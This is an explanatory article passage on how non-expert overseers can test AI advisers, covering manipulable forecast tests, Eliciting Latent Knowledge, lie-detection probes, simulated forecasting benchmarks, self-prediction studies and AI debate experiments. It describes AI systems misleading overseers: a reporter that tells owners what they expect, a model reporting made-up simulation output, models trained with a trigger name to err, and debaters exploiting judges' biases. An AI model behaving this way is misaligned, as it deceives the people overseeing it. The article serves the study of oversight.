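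This works even for a single event, with no record. But it assumes that ignorant experts are very pessimistic and believe their rival may be informed. Two ignorant experts both collect the bonus if they give the same forecast, as two copies of an AI system probably would.

An overseer can also make an assumption about how the data arise. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) assumes that order doesn't matter, so a wet week followed by a dry one is as likely as the reverse. The weather then behaves like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. With an infinite record, the paper constructs a test of day-by-day forecasts that true experts pass and ignorant ones can't manipulate. With any finite record, an ignorant expert can still pass any test that true experts can rely on passing.

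Stronger assumptions make an expert easier to test but less useful. If the council knew that each day had the same chance of rain, independent of other days, it could estimate that chance by counting wet days and wouldn't need a forecaster. Overseers who know little therefore have better grounds for preferring one adviser to another than for calling either reliable.

### Judging advice that nobody followed

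Even comparing advisers is difficult if they recommend different actions and the overseer sees the result of only one. Othman and Sandholm's result about dishonest recommendations also stemmed from this missing information. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) examines the problem for a decision maker and an adviser who compete to look better informed. Its main example is a government and its opposition, with voters as the overseer.

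In each round, both sides name an option, but voters see only how the government's choice turns out. One side knows everything the other knows, plus something useful. Each side cares only about winning the voters' final verdict, which depends on the average of the scores given each round.

If both sides choose at the same time, voters can identify the better-informed side in the long run. The government gains points equal to the resulting benefit when the two sides name the same option, and loses that benefit divided by the number of other options when they differ. It wins if its long-run average is at least zero. The government tries to match the opposition, the opposition tries to avoid a match, and the side that knows more about the options has an advantage. This is surprising, because if both sides named the option they thought best, voters might see the same record whichever side knew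 more.

A scoring test that always identifies the better-informed side can reward the government for choosing the worse option. Suppose everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1. If the government usually chose the better option, the opposition would name the other one and win. The government's best strategy is to choose the better option only 10% of the time, which gives the public an average of 1.8 instead of 9. Babichenko proves that with two options, no such test can guarantee more than half of the attainable welfare, which a government could achieve by tossing a coin.

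That is a worst case, and it applies only to tests that average the same score over all rounds. Voters could instead test the two sides only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on (100 of the first 10,000 rounds), and give the government a small reward for good results in the other rounds. In the long run the public would lose almost nothing, and voters would identify the better-informed side with a probability as close to 100% as they liked. This needs a very long series of decisions, which few governments get.

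If the adviser or the decision maker acts after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test works in general. This is the usual order in politics, where an opposition responds to what a government has decided. A test can work when one option is safe, with a known result, the other is risky, and the adviser speaks first. The overseer can then ignore the rounds in which the decision maker plays safe and check the advice against the result in the others. If the decision maker goes first, an adviser may know that playing safe was a mistake but can't prove it, because nobody sees what the risky option would have done. A council facing such choices should therefore have its critics put their advice on record before it decides.

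Asking for predictions removes the difficulty. Babichenko shows that if both sides must forecast the result of whatever the government chooses, the overseer can compare their squared errors, and the better-informed side wins. An adviser who speaks before the decision would give one forecast for each option. Voters then need to see only what happened, and the government can be rewarded separately for good results. The overseer can test a forecast such as "if you do this, it will cost £3 million", though still not the claim "we would have done better".

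### Answers the overseer would believe

All these tests assume that the overseer can at least see what happened. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu dropped this assumption in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which asks how to get an AI system to report things it knows but people can't check. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the diamond's owners watch through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, has learned to predict what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the owners still see a diamond, but the predictor may have to represent the theft internally to predict the video correctly.

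The developers now train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They reward it for answers that match their own. It could become a translator, which reports the information in the predictor's state, or a simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

| What happens | What the owners believe | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
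|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fools the camera | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

The reporters are equally good on the first two rows. If the third kind of case gets into the training data, the owners label it wrongly and the simulator scores better. Leaving out every case the owners are unsure of doesn't help, because they feel sure about the third kind.

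Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many remedies, such as having other AI systems help the people who label the data, or penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. For each remedy, they described a situation in which training could still produce a simulator. For example, better-informed labellers would catch this theft, but a simulator could then imitate better-informed people and mislead them about a cleverer theft. A contest in 2022 drew 197 further proposals. The organisers paid prizes for promising ideas but did not consider the problem solved.

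One reply is that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets too high a standard by seeking a method that works in the worst case. Real training might produce a translator without special measures. The predictor has already computed whether the diamond is there, and reading off that result could be easier than modelling a person's reasoning about a video. But a translator and a reporter that models a person's reasoning look the same in every case the overseer can check.

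Conditional questions help with part of the problem if the overseer chooses the condition well. One useful question is "If a guard goes in and tests the stone, what will the guard report?" This is an interventional conditional, and the owners can make its condition true by sending in a guard. After the theft, the translator predicts that the guard will find only a picture, while the simulator predicts a diamond because the owners expect one. If the owners send in a guard on a few randomly chosen occasions and train the reporter on the results, the simulator starts to score worse. When the reporter can't tell which inspections will take place, training favors accurate predictions about all of them. By contrast, "If the camera is accurate, is the diamond there?" is useless, because both reporters can truthfully say yes and the danger is that the camera is inaccurate.

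This method fails if the thief leaves a fake good enough to fool the guard. Both reporters would correctly predict that the guard will report a diamond. The owners can therefore reward honesty about what any inspection they could carry out would show, but not about facts that no such inspection would reveal. A simulator can adapt by reporting what people would conclude after the best available inspection. Coherence checks don't rule it out either, since it can imitate a person whose mistaken beliefs are coherent.

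Later researchers have looked for knowledge inside the model instead of relying on its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) searched a model's internal activity for a signal that took opposite values for a statement and its negation. The method used no human judgements of what was true, yet across six models it was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. But in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proved that many signals other than truth also have this property. When they added an invented character's opinion to the text, the method often detected that opinion instead of the truth, which is the mistake a simulator would make.

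Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested a more direct approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. The models separated true statements from false ones less well when Bob appeared, and the best detector recovered 89% of that loss. On questions harder than those used to train the detector, it still recovered 75%. The second result matters for an overseer who can label only easy questions and hopes the detector will work on harder ones.

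But these models had a single crude habit, and the researchers knew all the right answers. Cooney and colleagues' later tests of lie detectors were less encouraging.

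## How accurately AI systems answer conditional questions

All of these methods need an adviser who knows how Y depends on X. Researchers can seldom tell from real events whether an AI system knows this, but they can tell from the simulated worlds in ForecastBench-Sim, because they can run each one many times.

Lee and colleagues pause a simulation, save its complete state and continue it 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a simulated dam leaks in 200 of the continuations and fails in 30 of those 200, the probability of failure given a leak is 15%, give or take about five percentage points because 200 is a limited sample. For an interventional question, they first make the change the question describes in the saved state. With both kinds of question, they can compare a model's answer with a probability instead of a single outcome.

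### Evidential questions in a strategy game

For evidential questions, the researchers used FreeCiv, a free version of the game Civilization, in which five computer-controlled civilizations build cities, make treaties and fight. They ran eight games to turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times. An AI model read a report on a game up to turn 60 and estimated the chance of a later event, such as two civilizations agreeing a ceasefire by turn 120. The researchers then revealed a fact about turns 61 to 90, such as a third civilization having gained at least four cities, and asked the same question again. 24 models answered 400 such pairs of question and fact.

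In 185 of the 400 pairs, the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. Models moved these forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Across all 400 pairs, giving models the fact made their forecasts worse by an average of 0.002 on the squared-error score, which is indistinguishable from no change. Only seven of the 24 models improved overall.

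A forecast can move in the right direction and still become less accurate. On the council's figures, finding a leak should raise the dam's risk of failure from 3.8% to 15%. An adviser who raised it to 40% would be off by 25 percentage points, compared with 11 if they had left it at 3.8%.

The table compares the models with two forecasts that ignored the revealed fact. The last column shows the size of error that would give the same score if made every time.

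| Forecast | Average squared error | Equivalent constant error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 24 models, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Best model (OpenAI's o3), after learning the fact | 0.089 | 30 points |
| How often similar events happened in the other games | 0.064 | 25 points |
| The true probability without the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

The base rate, in the third row, did better than any model. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the base rate draws on thousands of continuations of the other seven games, and the models had seen none of them. The models also read only a partial report, while the true probabilities depend on everything in the saved game. The comparison is still useful, because an overseer can often look up a base rate, such as how often dams of the same type have failed.

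The last row suggests that most of the error was present before the models received the news. A forecaster who started from the true probability and ignored the news would have scored 0.015, far better than any model that used it. On the game's ordinary questions, the models' forecasts correlated only 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The models seem to have lacked enough knowledge of how these games develop, and a single fact couldn't make up for that.

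The models had particular trouble with facts that looked easy to use. In 56 pairs, the fact concerned the same quantity as the question. For example, a model might be told that a civilization had lost three cities, then asked to estimate how many it would have later. These facts made forecasts worse for 23 of the 24 models, by 0.053 on average. Forecasts from Claude Opus 5, one of the most capable models tested, got worse by 0.082. In the other 344 pairs, forecasts improved by 0.006 on average.

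Many overseers worry mainly about rare events. Lee and colleagues tested how well models forecast such events in a version of the city-building game SimCity. For 940 events such as earthquakes and train crashes, the true probability averaged 1.5%. Every model's average forecast was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%. A council that lowers the water behind a dam whenever the forecast risk exceeds 2% might therefore do so at almost every sound dam.

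Models may behave differently in the real world than in a game, but in both they underestimated the chance of high values. When models forecast quantities in the strategy game 150 turns ahead, they gave a level that they thought had a 25% chance of being exceeded. The outcome exceeded that level about 56% of the time. When they made the same kind of forecast 20 weeks ahead on historical records of measles in the United States, the outcome exceeded the level 82% of the time.

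### Interventional questions in an epidemic

For interventional questions, the researchers simulated an infectious disease spreading among 5,000 people, at four different levels of contagiousness. They told an AI model how contagious the disease was and how many people had caught it by day 20. The model then forecast how many more would catch it by day 40 or day 60 if a given share of the population received a vaccine on day 21. The vaccine cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%.

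The second column of the table gives the median number of new infections by day 40 in the least contagious world. The other columns give error scores averaged over all four worlds and both dates. A score of zero means a perfect match with the continuations. The last column is for a baseline that ignores the vaccine and assumes infections will rise as they did in the other worlds without a vaccine.

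| Share vaccinated | New infections by day 40 | Models' average error | Error when ignoring the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,669 | | |
| 25% | 863 | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 388 | 0.69 | 2.46 |
| 90% | 55 | 0.34 | 4.67 |

All 23 models with complete answers beat this baseline overall. It was easy to beat when nearly everyone received the vaccine, because the epidemic then almost stopped. At 25% coverage, four models did worse than the baseline. Twenty-two of the 23 also did better than they would have by repeating their own forecasts for an epidemic without a vaccine, which is better evidence that they used the information about the vaccine.

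A model that misjudges the epidemic will score badly even if it gets the vaccine's effect right, so these scores don't measure how well it understands that effect. The questions also didn't test for the main danger of interventional questions, mistaking a correlation for an effect. In the dam example, the records were misleading because managers lowered the water only behind leaking dams. In the simulation, by contrast, vaccination didn't depend on who was ill, and the prompt stated how well the vaccine worked. Potash's question about batteries did allow a correlation to be mistaken for an effect, and DeepSeek V4-Pro made that mistake.

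These results also do not establish that models are better at interventional questions than at evidential ones. The two tests used different worlds and baselines, and the vaccine had a large effect, while 174 of the 400 facts in the strategy game seem to have changed the true probability by less than three points.

The epidemic test shows that models failed to use information they had. The report contained everything needed to solve the textbook equations for an epidemic. On the questions without a vaccine, a forecast from those equations came within 2% to 12% of the true median. Only seven of the 24 models did better, so the others would have improved by doing the calculation.

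### Time to reason and tools to calculate

Where Lee and colleagues could control how much the models reasoned, they used the lowest setting or a small reasoning budget. In the epidemic test, eight models did no visible reasoning before they answered. The scores therefore probably understate what the same models could do with more reasoning.

The researchers made one small check of this, on 200 of the strategy game's ordinary questions. They moved seven models up to the next reasoning setting, and five improved slightly. The new setting was still modest, and the check didn't cover conditional questions.

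*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026), an Oxford study of whether models revise probabilities as Bayes' rule requires, found a much larger benefit from reasoning. The rule multiplies each possibility's starting probability by the chance of the new evidence if that possibility is true, then scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a dam has a 20% chance of leaking, and damp patches appear below 60% of leaking dams and 10% of sound ones. If someone finds a damp patch, the products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a leak and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no leak, so the chance of a leak rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%.

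In the main test, a model had to identify a protein as one of eight invented types by choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the rules for how likely each type was to produce each result. The researchers compared the model with a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly.

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Five models without reasoning, simple rules | The correct type ended up with a probability more than 30 points lower than under the exact program |
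| Three models with reasoning, simple rules | Almost exact answers, however many experiments they had seen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, rules too complex for an exact formula | Large errors |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning and code, same complex rules | Close to the best available answer, and as good as the program at finding the correct type |

With the simple rules, the remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. With the complex ones, Gemini identified the need to run a simulation, but when it couldn't run one, it sometimes reported made-up output. An overseer who receives a probability from an AI system's "simulation" should therefore ask for the code and rerun it.

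In a second test, based on the game Twenty Questions, a model had to guess an animal without being given any probabilities, so the researchers could check only whether its conclusions agreed with its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped again, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The protein test didn't require models to estimate the starting probabilities, which is what a council most needs an expert to do. In the dam example, the researchers would have supplied the 20%, the 60% and the 10%, and the model would only have had to combine them. An engineer's main contribution is knowing how often damp patches appear below leaking dams. In the strategy game, the models had to estimate such numbers themselves and did badly. Neither study shows whether more reasoning would improve those estimates. An overseer can reasonably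 trust a reasoning model with code to do the arithmetic, but should ask it to list its starting probabilities so that someone else can check them.

### Irrelevant conditions and fragile beliefs

An overseer might also ask an AI system whether someone else's conditional statement is reasonable. In an October 2025 study, Orth and colleagues had four models rate 144 statements about everyday situations from 0 to 100. In one situation, Nicole, a pale woman with sensitive skin, wants a tan. The condition is relevant in "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned" but not in "If Nicole knows what a computer is, then she will get sunburned."

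All four models gave higher ratings when the conditional probability was higher, but relevance affected their ratings by different amounts. After adjusting for probability, the larger Qwen 2.5 model rated statements with a supporting condition about 30 points higher than those with an irrelevant one. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, the difference was only one point, but it rose to about 30 when the researchers asked the model to reason step by step. The models were also less consistent than people in combining probability with relevance, and the larger models were not always closer to human judgments. These are old models, so the exact figures matter less than the effect of the prompt. An overseer could explicitly ask a model whether the condition is relevant to the conclusion.

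New assumptions can also weaken a model's confidence in things it already accepts. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this for 12 open models. They first sorted statements into those a model accepts, those it rejects and those it is undecided about. They then took each accepted statement P and assumed each of the other statements x that the model didn't reject:

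Stability of P = share of these statements x for which P(P | x) stays above the model's threshold for acceptance

A typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief about a medicine therefore fell below the threshold under more than a quarter of the assumptions. Most of these assumptions presumably concerned other medicines and should have made no difference. The researchers estimated the probabilities from the models' internal activity, and the size of the scores depends on their method.

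The scores were also somewhat related to the models' behaviour. The researchers paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but different stability, then challenged the model's answers three times in conversation. Confidence in the less stable belief fluctuated more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was statistically clear in only 11. An overseer therefore can't assume that two equally confident answers will hold up equally well under questioning, and an answer that does hold up may still be false.

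More capable models' stated probabilities seem to be fairly good predictors of how the models will act. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 kinds of question about each of 500 cases in each of three fields. In the medical field, a model might estimate a patient's chance of kidney disease, decide whether to order a test, or decide again after learning that missing a case was twice as bad as testing a healthy person. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, and stated probabilities were fairly good measures of that number. An overseer could therefore ask for a probability and use it to predict what the system would recommend if the mistakes were weighted differently. This shows only that the system is predictable, and its probability could still be wrong.

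### Would the system have decided otherwise?

A council might ask its AI adviser, "Would you still have recommended lowering the water if the inspector hadn't reported damp patches?" This is an interventional question about the adviser itself, and the council can check the answer because an AI system, like a simulated world, can run again from the same starting point. The council can run the system 30 times with the inspector's report in the prompt and 30 times without it, then compare the recommendations.

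In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such checks. They had the model Gemma 3 explain code that returns a random whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 runs, it described the range wrongly, for example as 2 to 9. The code's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 runs. In another case, a model invented a file name because its instructions told it to reply with no other text. Without that rule, it replied that the file was missing. A full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2.

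Asking the system takes even less effort, but its answers are much less reliable. One check is the rewriting test, in which a model edits a question to change its own answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) gives an example in which a model solved a maths problem about the weight of a parcel, then had to change the problem so that the answer would be 25. When it solved its new version, it got 26. The paper reports that such rewrites often failed to produce the intended answer, and that leaving the original answer in the conversation had a large effect on the second one.

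A successful rewrite can be informative if the change is small. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a model wrongly judged that "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball. When asked for the smallest change that would reverse its judgment, it changed the animal to a cat. This suggests the model had assumed the animal was a dog.

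Models are even worse at predicting their own general behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models under various conditions did things such as give in to pressure, misuse a tool or lie. They then asked the models to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between predicted and measured rates would mean the predictions tracked behaviour perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation.

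| What the researchers asked | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| How would you behave? | 0.04 |
| The same, after showing the model the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| How would capable AI agents in general behave, given the same test questions? | 0.28 |

The models showed no special knowledge of themselves. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did, and this was also true of the most capable models. Models also described themselves as less likely to do harm than AI agents in general. An overseer who wants a prediction might get a slightly better one by asking about "a typical AI system", which at least removes this favourable bias.

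Earlier research had suggested that models do have some special access to themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. Critics replied that a model predicts any similar model well, and that it is most similar to itself. This dispute matters less to an overseer than whether the predictions are accurate.

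*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view of explanations, arguing that a model's explanation of a particular decision helps an observer predict what it will do in similar cases. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results, because explaining one decision is a different task from predicting how one will behave in general. The paper also warns that a badly chosen case can make a test of an explanation unfair. In its example, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. Asking an observer to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill then mostly tests whether the observer can guess what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

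Training may improve a model's answers about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of experiments, and the models became substantially better at predicting whether a change to a prompt would change their behaviour, including for kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Blandfort and Pawar had less success with a different method, training a model on its own record. The model learned to make some narrow predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

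Karvonen and colleagues had one AI system predict whether a change to a prompt would matter to another model, with and without three tools for reading that model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions.

Since rerunning the system with a fact changed answers the question directly, an explanation is most useful for suggesting which fact to change. A council that had overlooked the inspector's report might learn from the adviser's explanation that it mattered, then delete the report and see whether the recommendation changes. The result can still mislead if the deletion changes several things at once, or if the system's answers shift with any small change in wording. The council can check for the second problem by also deleting something irrelevant of about the same length and seeing whether the recommendation stays the same.

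## Whether non-experts judge better when AI systems argue opposing sides

Rerunning an AI system shows which facts its answer depends on, but not whether the answer follows from them. If the engineer says a leaking dam has a 15% chance of failing, the council still can't check how the engineer got from the leak to 15%. It could ask a second adviser to argue against that reasoning. Councillors who would never have found a weak point themselves may understand it once the adviser points it out.

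In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI system picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function to defend it, and the reviewer disputes one step, which uses a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

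A person questioning a single adviser would have had to think to ask about the version. Researchers call questioning a single adviser "consultancy". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in this position. In most experiments, researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In "open consultancy", the adviser argues for whichever answer it chooses, which is closer to ordinary use. If the adviser is usually right, debate is much less likely to do better than open consultancy.

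### When nobody can find the flaw

The debate about the program broke a long argument into a chain of conditional steps. The change works if the function works, the function works if the library behaves as documented, and the library does so if the company runs the documented version. At each step the opponent picks one condition to dispute, so the judge checks only the last condition disputed. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate a judge must read to decide correctly, and concludes that very little can be enough, even for complex questions.

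Debate works only if the opponent can find the bad step in a dishonest argument. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them may be practically impossible. The dishonest debater splits the claim into parts, each stating that the number has no factors in a certain range. Both debaters know that one part is false, but neither knows which, so the opponent has to guess. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

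Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to let the opponent say that the argument contains a mistake without having to locate it. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system (the prover) makes the argument and the other (the estimator) gives only probabilities.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
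3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. These imply a new probability for the main claim. On average, the prover gains if it differs from the earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that as the main claim. At the last level a person judges the claim directly.

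Suppose an engineer splits an argument for a dam's safety into ten steps, all of which must hold. One step contains a mistake that neither the estimator nor the prover can locate. The estimator can give each step a 90% chance of being right and say that exactly one is wrong, which gives the whole argument a zero chance of holding. To gain on average, the prover must find a step where 90% is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover picks a step at random, says 90% is too low, and a person then checks the step, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an expected gain of zero.

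The main theorem compares an honest prover with any other. Here d is the number of times the debate splits a claim, ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the subclaims, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power:

Honest prover's expected reward ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

Any prover's expected reward ≤ P(prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The first line holds for all but a small share of questions, whatever the estimator does. The second line is an average over questions and holds if the estimator plays well. If η is negligible, a prover who is right 60% of the time can expect at most 60% of what an honest prover is guaranteed in expectation. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, so it doesn't have to solve the problem that makes the flaw hard to find.

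The honest prover must know the answer to every subclaim that might come up, and people must judge the last-level claims correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that this changes the conclusion is at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the majority takes mistakes in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In the ten-step argument for the dam, a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 10. Training needs roughly ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, arguments like the one about the drug need about 64 debates, and arguments like the one about the dam need about 1,000.

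If every way of splitting a true argument is unstable, the honest prover may lose, because the estimator can defeat the argument by doubting many steps slightly. A false argument still can't win on average. This failure is better for a council than approving unsound plans, even though some sound plans won't be approved. But it limits which conditional assessments the method can support. An engineer's conclusion may pass if it rests on several independent lines of evidence, but may not if it requires every step in a long chain to hold.

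A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by defining stability through each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the others. The guarantee is still purely theoretical, because the proof shows that a good estimator exists but builds it using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The computing power needed also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so splitting an argument into ten parts at once would take an extremely large amount.

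### People who check a single adviser

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that non-experts could catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests a simpler explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5 against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Many had probably answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

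That strategy can beat the model without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model answers 70% of every type of question correctly. The combined score is 20% + 80% × 70%, or 76%. The advantage disappears once a newer model can correctly answer every question the person can. The explanation doesn't cover the study's other task, in which people answered questions about a long story they had no time to read, and the number of messages made no difference.

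An earlier and longer version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports two new experiments in full. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and the AI system's first answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People gave an answer, chatted with the system and answered again. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each possible answer before the chat.

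| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after the chat, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The AI system alone | 75% |

Without the arguments, people did significantly worse than if they had accepted every answer from the system. The overall benefit of the two arguments was not statistically significant. But the arguments did help on the questions that the system got wrong, where an overseer most needs help, and people who had read them moved less towards the system's answer. This comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating. However, people who had read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities, apparently because trusting a system that is right three times in four is a good policy on average.

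In 72 cases, someone answered correctly although the system's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the system switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. In 40, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from different replies, or both. Like other coherence checks, questioning the system this way wouldn't expose an adviser whose false story is consistent.

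In the second experiment, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" (it was right 75% of the time). Half also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

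After their research, the people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group beat GPT-4. People became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant who found nothing to dispute the answer concluded that it must be right. Legal and medical specialists and a Lojban expert later examined the research lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. They thought only 39% of the suggestions would have helped a non-expert find the right answer.

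Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Some increase would be reasonable even without bias, because finding no mistake is weak evidence that an answer is right, just as a clean audit report is weak evidence that a system is sound. If people who researched GPT-4's answers caught one in five wrong ones and never doubted a right one, finding no mistake would raise the chance that GPT-4 is right only from 75% to 79%.

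### People who judge debates

The first experiments on debate mostly used questions about a story. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not, but these experiments partly tested whether debaters could show the judge the relevant hidden passages. When AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed.

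Newer studies use questions on which people already have opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged the truth of claims, such as one about cloth masks, after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant that argued for a randomly assigned side.

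| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's advantage was clear overall and for people with mainstream views, but not statistically significant for sceptics. People also gave better probabilities after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for consultancy (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did after listening to a single consultant.

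How debate compares with consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. The published session counts imply that people were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If these rates stayed the same, a consultant that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would lead people to it at least as often as the debates did. Debate is therefore most useful when an overseer has good reason to distrust the consultant. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

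The largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, which was not a significant change. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

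An overseer can get more accurate judgments from non-experts by combining their votes. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes of small groups by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Across the debate and discussion experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A council could have each member read a debate and vote separately, and seek other evidence when few members feel sure.

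Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI-written debates about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early impression, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon or going on at length. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimates were too uncertain to show whether some tricks worked better than others. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect might be smaller with an average debater, though it might be larger with one trained to win.

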